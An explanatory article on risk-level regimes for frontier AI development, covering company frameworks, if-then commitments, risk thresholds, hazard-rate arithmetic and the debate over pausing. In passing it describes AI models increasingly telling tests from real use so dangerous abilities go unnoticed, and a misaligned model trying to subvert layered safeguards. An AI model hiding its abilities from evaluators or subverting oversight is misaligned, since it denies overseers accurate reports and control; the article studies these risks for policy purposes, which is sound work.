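# Risk-level regimes for AI development: how assumptions about danger lead to different policies

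## What is a risk-level regime?

A risk-level regime sorts AI development into levels of estimated danger and sets required actions for each level. At low levels, developers may train and release new models freely. At higher levels, they must add protections first, slow down, or stop. AI companies have written such regimes for themselves since 2023. The European Union, South Korea and California have passed laws that partly overlap with these regimes, and researchers have proposed stricter versions that would hold back development itself. Most of these schemes concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable yet built.

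### A rule about novices and weapons

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a model reaches the level "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help has to go beyond what that person could get from the tools of 2021. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI has to secure it against theft and put strong safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it.

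OpenAI first applied the rule three months later, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and do multi-step research. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) stated that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, the company still treated the launch as High and activated the safeguards.

The real case was less clear than the textbook version of such a regime, in which testers find that a model can help a novice and the prescribed steps follow. It was also not the only unclear case. *Activating ASL-3 protections* records that two months earlier Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would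 help people with a basic scientific background develop such weapons. Its policy already applied the stricter standard to any model that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

The ChatGPT agent launch contains all the parts of a regime:

| Part | Meaning | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | A band of estimated danger | High, with one level, Critical, above it |
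| Threshold | The line at which a level begins | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Trigger | The observation that sets a required action in motion | A precautionary judgement, without definitive evidence of the ability |
| Safeguard | Any measure that lowers risk, such as access limits, monitoring or protection against theft | Protections against misuse, and security for the model |
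| Decision-maker | Whoever assigns the level and approves the next step | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees |

The threshold and the trigger differ because nobody can observe the dangerous ability directly without letting novices attempt real weapons. Testers instead observe stand-ins, such as a model's answers to questions about laboratory work. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on automated tests indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group then weighs those scores with other evidence. A developer can therefore set a sensible threshold and still fail to notice when a model crosses it.

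### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a named action if a named threshold is reached. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through a weapons example. Suppose a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone could use to run a copy, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice, that means pausing before the model gains this ability, so the commitment can include a buffer that triggers the required action when tests suggest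 the ability is near.

Part of the commitment's appeal is political. Someone who expects dangerous models within a year can support it because protections will follow soon, and someone who expects them never to arrive can support it because it will require only some testing. They still have to agree on where the line lies and what must happen when it is reached. According to the Carnegie Endowment piece, whether any such commitment is wise depends on those details.

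Thresholds set early can also lose their force. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment people might have written in 2020 to pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The essay argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should pause now as if they had made that commitment. Companies never made it, so the argument doesn't bind them, but it does identify a weakness of the method. Behaviour that seems an obvious reason to stop when it is still far off can become familiar by the time it arrives. Writing the rule down in advance helps prevent some of this change in attitude. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and pointed out that it had first published its framework in December 2023, well before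 models came near such levels.

### Capability, risk and compute

Thresholds differ in what they measure. A capability threshold, such as the novice rule, is a stated model ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a stop once a model reaches it. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, used as a rough sign of capability, above which rules apply. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

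The easier a quantity is to measure, the less relevant it tends to be to risk. A developer can forecast the computation before training starts, but computation is a very imperfect guide to danger. People care about harm, but estimates of its likelihood remain highly unreliable. Capability is easier to measure than the likelihood of harm and more relevant than computation. Still, two models with the same skill in biology can pose very different risks if one runs behind a monitored service and anyone can download the other. Risk also depends heavily on how many people want to do harm and how well society has prepared.

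Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger, and risk thresholds as the principled basis for setting the capability thresholds. They add that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that company frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds of the kind common in aviation and nuclear power.

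### Which risk a level describes

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied safeguards. A model with a dangerous ability can still carry a small residual risk if the safeguards work. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to develop and deploy further only if residual risks would stay below their thresholds, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model at all. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* reproduces the text. A developer can set out its grounds for going ahead in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

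Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including from competitors' models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak protections, releasing another may add little risk. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements in that situation, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. This reasoning is sound for one company at one moment but flawed across an industry, because every developer can correctly find its own addition small while the total keeps growing. An assessment that gives only the marginal figure would hide that growth, so it is good that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers both absolute and marginal risk, which the commentator Zvi (2026) also welcomes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

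The source of the danger also matters. Misuse means that a person uses a model for harmful ends. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons*). Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The worry there is a misaligned model, which behaves in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI plans different defences for the two. Against malicious users, it relies on refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access. For a misaligned model, OpenAI would have to show that the model cannot carry out the harm on its own, that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers would catch and stop it, or that it lacks the access it would need.

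Automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors, is relevant to both dangers. When each improved system speeds up the next improvement, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. A model meets one of OpenAI's criteria for Critical if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. At that speed, new abilities could appear faster than people can test for them.

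All of that could happen before any customer uses the model. Companies use new models on their own work, often with access to code and computers that no outside user has, and a regime that checks models only at release would miss this period. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whatever the release plans. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The protections for outside users included stronger resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Inside the company, OpenAI added stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions, monitoring of the model's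 complete activity, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, for the main kinds of misalignment it considers, catastrophe is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use.

### The models from biology and nuclear power

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. The lowest covers organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and the highest covers agents such as the Ebola virus, which staff handle inside sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on this system.

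Nuclear safety offers two further precedents. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories by how far the consequences of an uncontrolled release could reach: beyond the site, across the site, or only near the source. Koessler and colleagues report that British regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A 2026 US proposal for a common hazard scale would bring a similar idea to AI.

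The practice of matching containment to danger, and deciding on the match beforehand, carries over to AI. The hazard categories are also useful because analysts ask how bad a release would be before they account for the barriers, much as an AI developer tests what a model can do with its refusals switched off.

AI models change more often than pathogens, whose classification a laboratory can rely on for years. In July 2025 OpenAI applied the High level to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. A year later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it was treating a whole family of models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including the cheapest, and Astra followed within two months. Engineers can also use decades of operating records to estimate how often a valve or pump fails, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes or near misses. Finally, a virus cannot tell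 when it is being tested, whereas Bengio and colleagues found that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

### Hazard rates

A level such as High gives no indication of how danger accumulates over time. For that, analysts use a hazard rate: the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the monthly rates over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe during the period is

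P = 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

The formula comes from multiplying chances of survival. If a month with hazard h is divided into n equal slices, each slice has a danger of h/n. The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − h/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−h) as the slices shrink. The chance of surviving several months is the product of the monthly chances, so the exponents add.

At 1 percent a month, H over a year is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Adding the months gives 12 percent, which is close, but adding is less accurate at higher rates. At 10 percent a month, it gives an impossible 120 percent over a year, while the formula gives about 70 percent. A rate of 1 percent a month for five years yields about 45 percent, so a rate that sounds tolerable for a month can be hard to defend if it is permanent.

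The same arithmetic works when the hazard rate changes. A rate of 2 percent a month for six months, then 0.5 percent a month for another six, gives H = 0.15 and a probability of about 14 percent. The arithmetic can also be used to estimate the effect of a risk ceiling, which is a cap on the hazard rate a developer may create. One developer at a ceiling of 0.1 percent a month creates a risk of about 1.2 percent over a year. Ten developers at that ceiling bring the total back to about 11 percent if their risks are independent. These rates are illustrative, since nobody can yet measure the true one.

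### Four answers

There are four broad policy responses to an estimate of how dangerous AI development is. The mildest is to carry on, leaving developers free to build and release as they see fit. The second is to carry on with conditions, such as tests, safeguards or limits on access. The third is pacing, which limits the speed of capability gains without ending them. The fourth is to stop, through either a pause or a halt. A pause is a temporary stop to capability gains with a stated end or condition for resuming. A halt has no fixed end, and governments or developers would lift it only once someone had shown that continuing was safe.

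These answers correspond roughly to judging the danger low, moderate, high or very high, though people who agree on the danger can still disagree about what delay would cost. Companies' own schemes tend to leave out slower development. Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, allows release with protections at moderate risk, forbids release at high risk and stops development at critical risk. Across the twelve developers in their comparison, the listed actions range from keeping records and adding safeguards to withholding a model or halting work on it, but do not include slowing development.

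## How does a judgement about danger become a policy?

Choosing among these four answers takes both an estimate of danger and a rule that links the estimate to an action. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent can apply different rules, often without stating them, so that one wants safeguards and the other wants to stop. Anthropic set out an early rule of this kind in March 2023, when it was still planning its first commitments tied to capability thresholds.

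### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from uncertainty about how hard it will be to build advanced AI that poses little risk to people. Building it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and the company divided that range into three scenarios. The company also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" case, which it did not define but for which it proposed the most drastic action.

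| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods largely suffice, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Help bring forward the benefits of AI, and perhaps turn to advising policymakers on structural risks |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough focused work can prevent it | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
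| Near-pessimistic | Undefined, but short of impossible | Direct collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one | Collect evidence that safety techniques fail, and raise the alarm |

Nobody knows which scenario describes the real difficulty of the problem, so Anthropic made finding out one of its top priorities. It wanted better techniques for making systems safe and better ways to tell how safe a system is. If a pessimistic scenario is real, the main evidence would be that the techniques fail, and the measurements would help convince everyone else.

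Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios could look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. It advised always acting on the assumption that a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario may still hold, until there is sufficient evidence against it.

This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem is easy, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or what acting on the assumption involves. Read strictly, it would mean halting immediately, since that is the action for the near-pessimistic case. Anthropic instead kept building while it looked for signs of trouble. It argued that some dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged that such safety research could also speed up the technology it was worried about.

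### A limit of one in a million

In June 2026 a writer on LessWrong objected that Anthropic's intermediate scenario, in which enough focused work can make AI safe, lacks a probability. If this means the work will *probably* succeed, the right action depends on how likely it is to fail. The writer would call for a halt, as in the near-pessimistic case, if a developer or an independent evaluator saw even a 1 percent chance that the next model would take over and cause human extinction. Most intermediate scenarios would then require a halt too. The writer proposed requiring at least 99.9999 percent confidence that a new system will not cause such a catastrophe, which limits the risk to one in a million. The writer thought existing models were too weak to pose a risk near that limit.

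The objection has merit. "Can" describes a possibility, so a company could keep believing that safety is achievable while taking a large chance of not achieving it. In a July 2025 podcast, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann could narrow the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI only to between 0 and 10 percent, a range that includes risks almost anyone would accept as well as risks almost nobody would.

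The proposed limit of one in a million equals the yearly risk to any one person that British regulators broadly accept from a nuclear plant. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 1 percent chance to 80 million. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) suggests an even stricter comparison with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Like a risk ceiling for each developer, a limit for each system still lets the total risk grow, to about one in 10,000 for a hundred models.

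Showing that a model meets the limit is much harder. NASA's managers and engineers disagreed by a factor of a thousand about the space shuttle's risk of catastrophic failure, even though it had already flown. Before *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the managers aimed for a risk of one in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put it at about one in 100.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very small estimates deserve suspicion. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe, X, gives its probability on the assumption that the argument, A, is sound. The full probability is

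P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The second term covers the possibility that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the second term is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues consider even that flaw rate optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

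A safety case for a powerful AI model would face the same problem. If the argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and a wrong argument meant a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the risk would be one in 100,000, ten times the limit. Adding a second, independent argument with the same chance of being wrong would help, because both would be wrong only once in a million. But independence is hard to get when the same company runs the same tests. In a 2025 post, an Anthropic researcher proposed about half a dozen separate safeguards, called bumpers, expecting that no model could subvert all of them at once. The researcher conceded that this approach largely means giving up on highly confident arguments for safety, and that using the same tests repeatedly would start to undermine them.

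Asking people to estimate the probability does not work much better. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists debate superforecasters, generalists known for accurate predictions, but after four months neither side had materially changed the other's view. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger put their estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent for the specialists and 0.3 percent for the superforecasters. Members of the public gave a median of 2 percent. When the researchers showed them the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, their median fell to one in 30 million, with some picking the lowest number on offer. The change in presentation lowered the median by a factor of 600,000, from far above the proposed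 limit to far below it.

No one can check such forecasts against results, either. If a thousand events each have a one-in-a-billion chance, almost certainly none will happen, and a forecaster who said one in a million will look as accurate as one who said one in a billion. Forecasters may also be estimating different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that no standard method exists for calculating its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an estimate of catastrophe also misses people's gradual and permanent loss of power, which may involve no catastrophe.

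A one-in-a-million limit therefore works as a burden of proof. Nobody could currently show that a model capable of taking over falls below it, so for such models it amounts to a halt until safety science improves a great deal. Supporters may welcome that. Price defends unequal burdens of proof by comparison with courts, which accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions, and emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Price answers the complaint that such caution would forbid almost everything by arguing that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore the danger, but a weaker defence of the limit, which would still forbid development after the risk had become tiny.

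### When restraint stops paying

Waiting has risks too, and the one-in-a-million rule does not count them. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, tries to weigh both sides. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was not writing on its behalf, names three factors in developing advanced AI safely:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
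- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step in development involves.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. Pacing, pauses and halts are all forms of it.

Restraint, safety research and risk evaluation depend on one another. Restraint gives people more time, but this reduces the risk only if they use the time, chiefly for safety research. Without risk evaluation, nobody can tell when to restrain development or when to lift the restraint. Carlsmith therefore prefers restraint in stages, with a safety standard for each new level of capability, to a single pause after which the race resumes as before.

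If humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, then refusing to slow down means, in Carlsmith's words, that "our plan is to die" in those scenarios. But delay also postpones the benefits of safe AI, including any protection against other threats to civilisation, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith puts the background risk from such threats at roughly 0.1 percent a year. If the first year of a pause lowered the risk from AI by a full percentage point, it would remove far more danger than it added. Once researchers have solved the easier problems, another year might lower the risk from AI by only 0.05 points. That year would add more danger than it removed, even if the remaining risk from AI was still several percent.

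For this reason Carlsmith criticises advocates who treat restraint as worthwhile at a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how fast the risk is falling. Carlsmith also criticises demands for formal proof or near-total consensus before development resumes. On Carlsmith's rough guess at the background risk, one year of waiting exposes civilisation to a thousand times the risk that the one-in-a-million rule would allow a new model. This comparison favours building only if advanced AI would soon remove much of the background risk, and Carlsmith doubts that the first years after its arrival would be safe. With ideal coordination, Carlsmith would still expect several years of restraint to be worthwhile, because the early reductions in risk should be easy to achieve.

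### A break-even example

A small calculation shows how this works. All its numbers are invented. Let the loss from a catastrophe be 100 and the cost of a delay be 1, both measured against building safe AI today. If the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from p₀ to p₁, it is worth its cost when

(p₀ − p₁) × 100 > 1.

The delay therefore has to lower the probability by more than one percentage point. Cutting the risk from 3 to 1.5 percent reduces the expected loss by 0.015 × 100 = 1.5, so the delay is justified. Cutting it from 30 to 29.5 percent reduces the expected loss by only 0.5, so the delay is not justified, even though the initial risk is ten times as high.

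It would be a mistake to conclude that developers facing a 30 percent risk should go ahead. They could also never build the system. Suppose that giving up its benefits for good would cost 20. The expected costs are then:

| Risk | Build now | Delay, then build | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 3 to 1.5 percent | 3 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 20 |
| Falls from 30 to 29.5 percent | 30 | 29.5 + 1 = 30.5 | 20 |

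Delay is best in the first row, and never building is best in the second. If the benefits forgone were worth 50 instead of 20, building now would be best in the second row. The case against a short delay is therefore separate from the case for building at all.

Carlsmith thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be a serious mistake, and that in practice restraint would be too incomplete for the decision to hold. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed a middle course. As Carlsmith describes it, developers would build AI tools instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. If tools could deliver most of the benefits, never building the more dangerous systems would sacrifice much less. Carlsmith expects more of the benefits to be lost than Aguirre hopes.

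The example also shows how delay can stop being worthwhile before a system is safe. After the first delay, the risk is 1.5 percent. If a second delay would again do as much harm as one percentage point of risk, but would lower the risk only to 1 percent, developers should build with a 1.5 percent risk of catastrophe, 15,000 times the LessWrong writer's limit. However, judging each delay separately can mislead. If a first delay cuts the risk from 30 to 29.5 percent and a second brings a breakthrough that cuts it to 20 percent, the first is worth taking because the two together lower the risk by 10 points and do only as much harm as 2 points of risk.

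Policy depends on both how high the risk is and how much an action would lower it. A regime based only on the level of risk would be more likely to require a delay at 30 percent than at 3 percent, even if the delay at 30 percent would barely lower the risk.

The reduction in risk from a policy is at least as hard to estimate as the level of risk, because it means predicting the results of research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger suggested testing whether a decision stays the same under rival forecasts. In this example, the decision changes. If a delay halves the risk, it lowers the specialists' figure of 3 percent by 1.5 percentage points, enough to justify the delay, but lowers the superforecasters' 0.3 percent by only 0.15 points, which is not enough. Under these assumptions, a policymaker would have to choose between the two groups' forecasts or find a less burdensome way to lower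 the risk.

### Why people with the same estimate disagree

Even people who agree on the probability of catastrophe can put different values into this calculation, partly because they expect progress to happen at different speeds. If dangerous systems are ten years away, researchers cannot study them during a pause today, so a year's delay may achieve little. If they are a year away, the same delay doubles the time available. Skilled forecasters have misjudged this speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that year. Fast progress can also make delay more valuable, because an extra month of safety research achieves more if AI systems can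 do much of the work.

How much a pause reduces risk depends on whether rivals pause too. A company that pauses alone may lower the total risk very little, or even raise it if less careful developers take the lead. Someone who expects rivals to join the pause will expect a much larger reduction.

People also disagree about how large the benefits are and who should count. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, as some of its advocates hope. Someone who considers only people alive today would then want a year's delay to lower AI risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone concerned with the survival of civilisation would compare the reduction with Carlsmith's background risk, and could accept a year's delay that lowered AI risk by little more than 0.1 points. If a year of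 safety research would lower the risk by 0.5 points, the first person would build and the second would wait, although they agree on every probability. Carlsmith gives future generations a great deal of weight, and favours several years of restraint partly for that reason.

Finally, a policy depends on whose consent developers need. The break-even calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. The LessWrong writer holds that all of humanity should have a say in how much extinction risk developers may take. On that view, a good expected outcome is not enough, just as good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient. Nobody has a practical way to ask eight billion people, and a decision to wait would also affect people who had no say in it, including patients who might otherwise have lived long enough for a cure.

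## How are risk levels and thresholds set?

Developers usually set a threshold by working backwards from a harm. They describe how a model could help cause it, identify the ability the model would need, and choose a test as a proxy for that ability. Then they decide which test result is too close to the danger and which safeguards that result requires. If any of these judgements is wrong, a threshold that looks precise can be in the wrong place.

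### From a harm to a threshold

Companies have mostly set thresholds for the same harms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research as typical subjects of their thresholds. The agreement may partly reflect imitation. Koessler and colleagues report that participants in discussions linked to the AI Action Summit warned against groupthink and wanted regular reassessment against a broad range of possible harms.

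"Biological weapons" is still too vague to test for. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines a scenario by its attacker, target and means. One scenario is a novice with basic scientific training who tries to use a known agent against civilians, and another is an expert team that designs a new agent. These scenarios lead to different thresholds because a model that greatly helps the novice may be of little use to the experts.

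The next step is to write out the path. In this model an attacker has to plan the attack, acquire the material, enhance it, prepare it for use, deliver it, and evade the institutions that try to prevent or trace such attacks. The chance of completing the whole path is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the stages before it:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a one-in-two chance of planning the attack properly and a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing everything after that. The overall chance is one in 2,000. A model that made the planning perfect could only double the overall chance, while one that raised the chance of success at a single difficult practical stage from 1 to 10 percent would multiply it by ten. A model's ability to help with hands-on laboratory work is therefore much more important to watch for than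 its knowledge of biology.

The formula can also underestimate the risk if an analyst misses one of the routes open to an attacker. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. Anterola and colleagues think the practical barriers hold for now, but that AI design tools and automated laboratories are weakening them.

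A good test of the ability leaves room for better models to score higher, has been checked by more than one group, and bears directly on the danger. No biological test meets all three conditions and covers the whole path. Models already score near the maximum on written questions about planning. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical know-how, leading models score about 52 percent and experts about 22 percent, but the test covers only part of the path. Anthropic's trials comparing people working with and without a model come closest to the real danger, but outsiders cannot repeat them. For delivery, Anterola and colleagues list no specific test.

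The developer then has to choose a score. Anthropic decided in advance that a doubling of participants' performance would be a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 raised performance by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while evaluators judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so nobody can tell whether the true factor for Opus 4.5 was below 2, or whether Opus 4.6 was in fact less helpful.

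A safety margin deals with this problem by placing the trigger before the danger. Suppose danger begins at a factor of 2, a trial's result can be 0.3 too low, and models may gain another 0.2 before the next trial. The trigger should then be 1.5, and both Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 would have set it off. (Anthropic had already placed both under stricter protections as a precaution.) The margin needs to be larger if testers test rarely or put less effort than attackers would into getting the best out of a model.

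Finally, the developer attaches safeguards that fit the path. Refusals, monitoring and account checks can stop a novice from getting laboratory help through a company's service. They do nothing once someone has stolen the model's weights, so reaching the same threshold usually requires better security too. To complete the rule, the developer would state how well the safeguards have to work, because a weak filter would otherwise be enough.

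### Starting from acceptable risk

A developer can go through all these steps without ever deciding how much risk is acceptable. A doubling of performance is a clear line, but it may be unclear why the line is there and not at a 50% increase. Koessler and colleagues propose deciding the acceptable risk first. Analysts would then use a risk model to find the capability level at which a system would exceed that risk, and this level would become the capability threshold. Developers would still make most decisions by testing whether a system has reached the threshold.

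Biological weapons again show how this could work, with invented numbers. Suppose attackers make two serious attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. A regulator decides that a model may add at most 0.001 successful attacks a year, or one in a thousand years. If N is the number of attempts, and P₀ and P₁ are the chances of success without and with the model, the rule is

N × (P₁ − P₀) ≤ 0.001.

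For the same limit on risk, the capability threshold depends on the number of attempts. With two attempts a year, the chance that each succeeds can rise from 0.001 to 0.0015, so the threshold is a factor of 1.5. With twenty attempts a year, it can rise only to 0.00105, a factor of 1.05, which is too small for any existing trial to detect. Nobody knows the number of attempts, and a helpful model might itself increase it.

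The calculation also determines how much risk the safeguards must remove. If attackers make two attempts a year and a model triples each attempt's chance of success, it adds 2 × 0.002 = 0.004 successful attacks a year, four times the limit. The developer could release the model only with safeguards that remove at least three quarters of the added risk.

Other industries do set numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues draw on US aviation guidance from 1988, under which a failure that would prevent a safe landing must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. This figure was based on accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Engineers assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible failures that would prevent a safe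 landing, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate. The British nuclear limits described earlier apply instead to a person's yearly risk of death.

AI developers have no such records for the harms they fear most. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts cannot observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they usually kill. Analysts have to ask experts how a hypothetical attacker would fare, and they will have no later record to check the answers against. Better laboratory studies would only partly help. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that biological data are uncertain, results vary with place and environment, and the role of hands-on knowledge is hard to quantify. Cybersecurity risks are easier to estimate because analysts have breach reports and can have models attack simulated networks.

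Deriving a threshold from a risk limit is useful even when the estimates are unreliable, because the developer has to write down the assumptions behind the threshold. Someone who believes there are twenty attempts a year can then see which assumption makes the threshold too lax.

### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold doesn't require these estimates. Developers know in advance how much computation they will use, so a regulator can require tests or notification before the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure, and developers with small budgets stay below the threshold.

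Better algorithms weaken the connection between computation and ability. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, a rate Anthropic has used as an illustration. If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train this year, enough to reach the EU's threshold, an equally capable model would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after, both below the threshold.

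Developers and users can also use more computation after training by letting a model work on a problem for longer. In a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which Anterola and colleagues use in their cybersecurity analysis, researchers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Performance improved by up to 59 percent and showed no sign of levelling off, although the computation used in training had not changed. This is a problem for capability thresholds too, because a model that fails a test with a small token limit may pass with a larger one, so the rule has to specify the limit.

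Experts disagree about how much weight compute should carry. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, invited 379 specialists, mostly from an OECD expert network. In September and October 2024, 166 of them rated some or all of 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The researchers also ran an open consultation between July and October, which drew 45 people.

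The experts were most divided over whether some thresholds should use training compute (average score 0.28). They agreed much more firmly that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). Support for using compute to select systems for closer examination averaged 0.79 among participants outside the private sector and −0.17 among those within it. In the consultation, 26 people wanted compute thresholds alongside other kinds, and only three thought compute was enough by itself. Using compute as a first filter best fits both the evidence and these answers, provided that regulators lower the threshold as algorithms improve or add other ways to catch efficient models.

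### Common minimums

Even where companies worry about the same harm, their thresholds can be hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues compared the published wording of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and tried to translate it into common quantities. They used expected harm for biological and cyber misuse, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm from each success. For automated AI research, which has no single path to harm, they used the speed of AI progress. They then looked for a minimum that every company could adopt and outsiders could check, while leaving companies free to set stricter thresholds.

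| Area | The companies' wording | Proposed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI describes abilities, Google DeepMind describes added harm, and Anthropic has no threshold | A model completes the whole 32-step simulated attack at least some of the time, on a budget of 100 million tokens |
| Biological weapons | All three describe help to attackers with limited expertise or resources | None yet |
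| Automated AI research | All three describe faster progress, but only OpenAI and Anthropic give a number | Progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months |

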